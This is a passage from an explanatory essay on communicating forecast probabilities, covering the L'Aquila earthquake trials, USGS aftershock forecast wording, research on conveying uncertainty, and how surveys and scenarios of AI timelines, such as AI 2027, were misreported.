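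Residents should also hear that there will probably be no large earthquake that week. Even if the 1% probability is exactly right each time, there is about a 50% chance that none of the first 69 such warnings will be followed by a large earthquake.

### L'Aquila

Italian officials faced a similar situation in 2009. Small earthquakes had become more frequent around L'Aquila in January, and some schools had evacuated. Gioacchino Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was issuing earthquake predictions based on radon gas. At least two proved false but still alarmed the public, and on 31 March the Civil Protection Department convened its Major Risks Commission in the city.

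*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) reports that the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official in a wiretapped call before the meeting that "we want to reassure the public". The deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, told reporters that there was "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". This was wrong, since small earthquakes raise the chance of a large one. The commission correctly concluded that a series of small shocks was not "a sure predictor of a strong event", but it left out the increase in risk.

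Late on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter were frightened, but Vittorini recalled official statements that each shock reduced the danger and persuaded them to stay indoors. A few hours later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building and killed them both. The earthquake killed 309 people in all.

Jordan, a seismologist, chaired an international commission on earthquake forecasting that the Italian government convened after the disaster. He estimates that the swarm had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps 100-fold. Even so, raising an alarm would have been over 100 times more likely to be wrong than not raising one. The officials had let themselves be drawn into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake was coming, and many people took their answer as a firm "no".

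#### The trials

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter, accusing them of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" about the danger of an earthquake. Many people thought they were on trial for failing to predict one, and an AFP report by Mackinnon (2014) opens by describing the case that way.

In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. The experts' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2014 the appeal judges cleared the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, published by Italy's geophysics institute, INGV, records that the country's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015.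 The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

Civil courts have ruled differently on the government's liability. One ordered it to compensate victims' families for De Bernardinis's reassurances, as L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* reports. In another case, over the deaths of seven students, a court ruled in 2022 that the prime minister's office was not to blame. An appeal court upheld that decision in 2024, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024).

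#### The proposed reforms

Jordan's commission recommended separating the role of scientists, who estimate the probabilities, from that of officials, who decide how to respond. It said agencies should publish probabilities regularly, in quiet times as well as in crises, so that people don't first see them in an emergency. Agencies should also weigh costs and benefits in advance and set the probabilities that trigger each level of alert. The commission recommended that they keep testing their models prospectively against long-term forecasts, and proposed using CSEP for the tests.

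California already had alert levels, but it applied them inconsistently. Jordan and Jones (2010) recall that the state issued a formal advisory in 2001 after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake near the San Andreas fault, but not in 2009 after a magnitude 4.8 even closer to the fault. California's expert council met within four hours of the 2009 earthquake, a week before the meeting in L'Aquila, and put the chance of a major earthquake at 1–5% over the next several days. No major earthquake followed. The council had shown that scientists could state a probability even when it was low and uncertain.

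### How agencies word aftershock forecasts

Only a few countries, including Italy, New Zealand and the United States, run official earthquake forecasting systems, according to *Towards Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Switzerland*. The USGS forecasts aftershocks over the next day, week, month and year. It gives the expected number of smaller aftershocks, the probability of damaging ones and the time of the next update. Readers can view a graphic, a plain-language commentary, a full table or the model's settings.

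After the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, the USGS forecast for 6 July 2019 gave a 9% chance of a larger earthquake within a week and a range of 250 to 3,600 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more, as reproduced in YubaNet's *July 6, 2019* (2019). The next day's update, in The Watchers' *M7.1 Ridgecrest Earthquake* (2019), lowered the chance to 3% and the range to 240 to 410. The USGS starts with the behaviour of similar past sequences and then factors in the aftershocks observed so far, which helps to narrow the range.

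A baseline makes these percentages easier to interpret. According to the USGS, an earthquake has about a 5% chance of being followed within a week by a larger one nearby. The first Ridgecrest forecast was nearly twice this baseline, and the second was below it.

During the Puerto Rico earthquakes of January 2020, USGS also described three scenarios for the next month, each with a probability, in its *Evening Update Thursday, January 16, 2020* (2020). The agency gave the most likely scenario a 79% chance and explained that only one of the three would occur.

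#### What users asked for and understood

*Meet the people where they are* (Schneider, Wein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with emergency managers, engineers, health specialists and others in El Salvador, Mexico and the United States. People in every profession and country often asked for maps of expected shaking, which the standard USGS aftershock page lacks. The map on that page shows only the area that the forecast covers. Needs differed more between professions than between countries, which is a reason to offer the same forecast in several forms.

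People may ask for something other than what they understand best. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (Schneider, McDowell and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of showing uncertainty on a map. All worked equally well for places where aftershocks were clearly likely. Maps of the lower and upper bounds worked significantly better than the others for places where the forecast was low but uncertain enough to imply possible danger.

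### Experiments on words, ranges and warnings

Forecasters can use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, but readers disagree about what those words mean. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people interpret terms used by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. In 24 countries, people tended to interpret the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions.

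*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as officials may fear. Telling people about uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of giving a numerical range. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website.

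Those experiments concerned facts about the present, such as unemployment figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended them to COVID-19 with an international survey of 10,519 people and a follow-up study. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, and the effect was similar for current and future numbers. Stating only that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both the figure and its source. Agencies therefore have good reason to publish ranges, although these studies measured trust soon after people read the figures, not after a forecast had failed.

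Maps can mislead people even when they show the uncertainty correctly. The National Hurricane Center's cone shows the probable path of a storm's centre, which stays inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. Damage can extend well outside it. In *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) found that many people misread the cone during Florida's 2004 hurricanes, for instance by paying too much attention to the line down the middle.

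Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, found that people often took the widening cone to mean that the storm would grow. People made this mistake less often with a map of many possible tracks, but they then wrongly judged a place to be in more danger if one of the tracks happened to cross it.

False alarms can make people less willing to respond. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. The comparison can't fully rule out other differences between places as the cause.

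In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to their decisions, but adding the probability of freezing improved them. This supports giving a probability with a warning. However, the volunteers saw the result of each decision, whereas residents given a 1% earthquake forecast may never see the earthquake happen.

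### Very small or weakly tested probabilities

EGU's *Statistical earthquake forecasting* (2023), a blog post by a seismologist, puts the chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake near the author's office in the next half hour at 0.0003%, and asks what anyone should do with such a number. Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada has similar doubts about much larger probabilities. Wang told Lin that California's 2016 warning described a rise from "practically impossible" to "extremely unlikely". Wang also argues that people can do little to prepare in a single day, so their preparations shouldn't depend on a daily forecast.

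Another objection is that the probabilities may be wrong. *On Operational Earthquake Forecast and Prediction Problems* (Kossobokov, Peresan and Panza, 2015) examined 1,060 days of a USGS website that used the STEP model to forecast strong shaking in California. The forecasts implied strong shaking in about 850 map cells, but it occurred in about 100. The five earthquakes responsible all struck where the site showed its lowest risk. Five earthquakes is a small sample, and STEP later did better in CSEP's live tests. Kossobokov also helped develop a rival method, one of the two algorithms whose reported successes Luen and Stark questioned. But the example shows that an official-looking map can reach the public before anyone has tested it properly.

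Those who favour publishing reply that without published forecasts, people will get them from other sources. Jordan and Jones describe rumours after California's 1992 Landers earthquake that seismologists knew another was coming and were hiding it to avoid panic. Denials only seemed to confirm the rumours, so Jordan and Jones think the best defence is a forecast that is always public. Lucy Jones, a seismologist, also points to cheap precautions, such as storing water and taking down breakable objects. In 2016 the city of San Bernardino closed its seismically unsafe city hall for two days.

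Jordan's commission conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term hazard maps, or systematically studied what people should do when the odds have risen but remain low. That is a good reason not to take costly measures, such as evacuating a city, on a 1% chance. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number. In L'Aquila, official silence would have left the public with Giuliani's predictions. An agency can publish a forecast and state how poorly tested its model is, and people can then take precautions that cost almost nothing, such as storing water.

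Publishing forecasts for another country raises further problems. The USGS already shares forecasts with a US humanitarian agency after destructive earthquakes abroad. In *Just Because We Can, Does That Mean We Should*, McBride, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask whether releasing these forecasts publicly could undermine local scientists or cause misunderstandings in other languages and cultures.

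### How AI forecasts get misreported

Reports about AI forecasts can also misstate what the forecasters predicted. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. After criticism, it corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

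The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the chance an expert gives rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel the expert expects to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. An expert who makes the same assumptions about the panel but expects a share of 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

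At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, so even the corrected figure is hard to interpret. The institute replied that it needed a question it could eventually score, and that the error did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts both points but suggests also asking experts directly for their own probability.

#### The most likely year and the median

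The title of the *AI 2027* scenario led to a different confusion, between the most likely year and the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that the team regarded 2027 as close to the most likely year for the takeoff in the scenario. The median can still be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with less than 10% in any later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is the end of 2029.

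The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets compared the year it had previously considered most likely with new estimates based on medians. Some outlets also mistook a projection using Lifland's assumptions for the view of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The table gives their actual medians for AGI.

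| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that both had moved their forecasts later. But they exaggerated the change by measuring it from 2027, which also made the original forecast look more confident than it was. The group acknowledges that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It could have prevented much of the confusion by printing the median, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2027, beside the title.

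#### A bolder summary

A summary can also mislead by leaving out what an event would mean. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. On its blog, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

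Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the full report's summary also explained the respondents' doubts. Some thought that the old human sample and the many data-heavy questions favoured AI, so an early win might be weak evidence of general forecasting ability. The blog kept the dates but reduced these doubts to a remark that the significance of the achievement was "debated". Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, and the blog's dates were accurate. But someone who read only the blog could easily have concluded that superforecasters expected AI to overtake them at forecasting in general by 2028, when the question was about a score on one benchmark.
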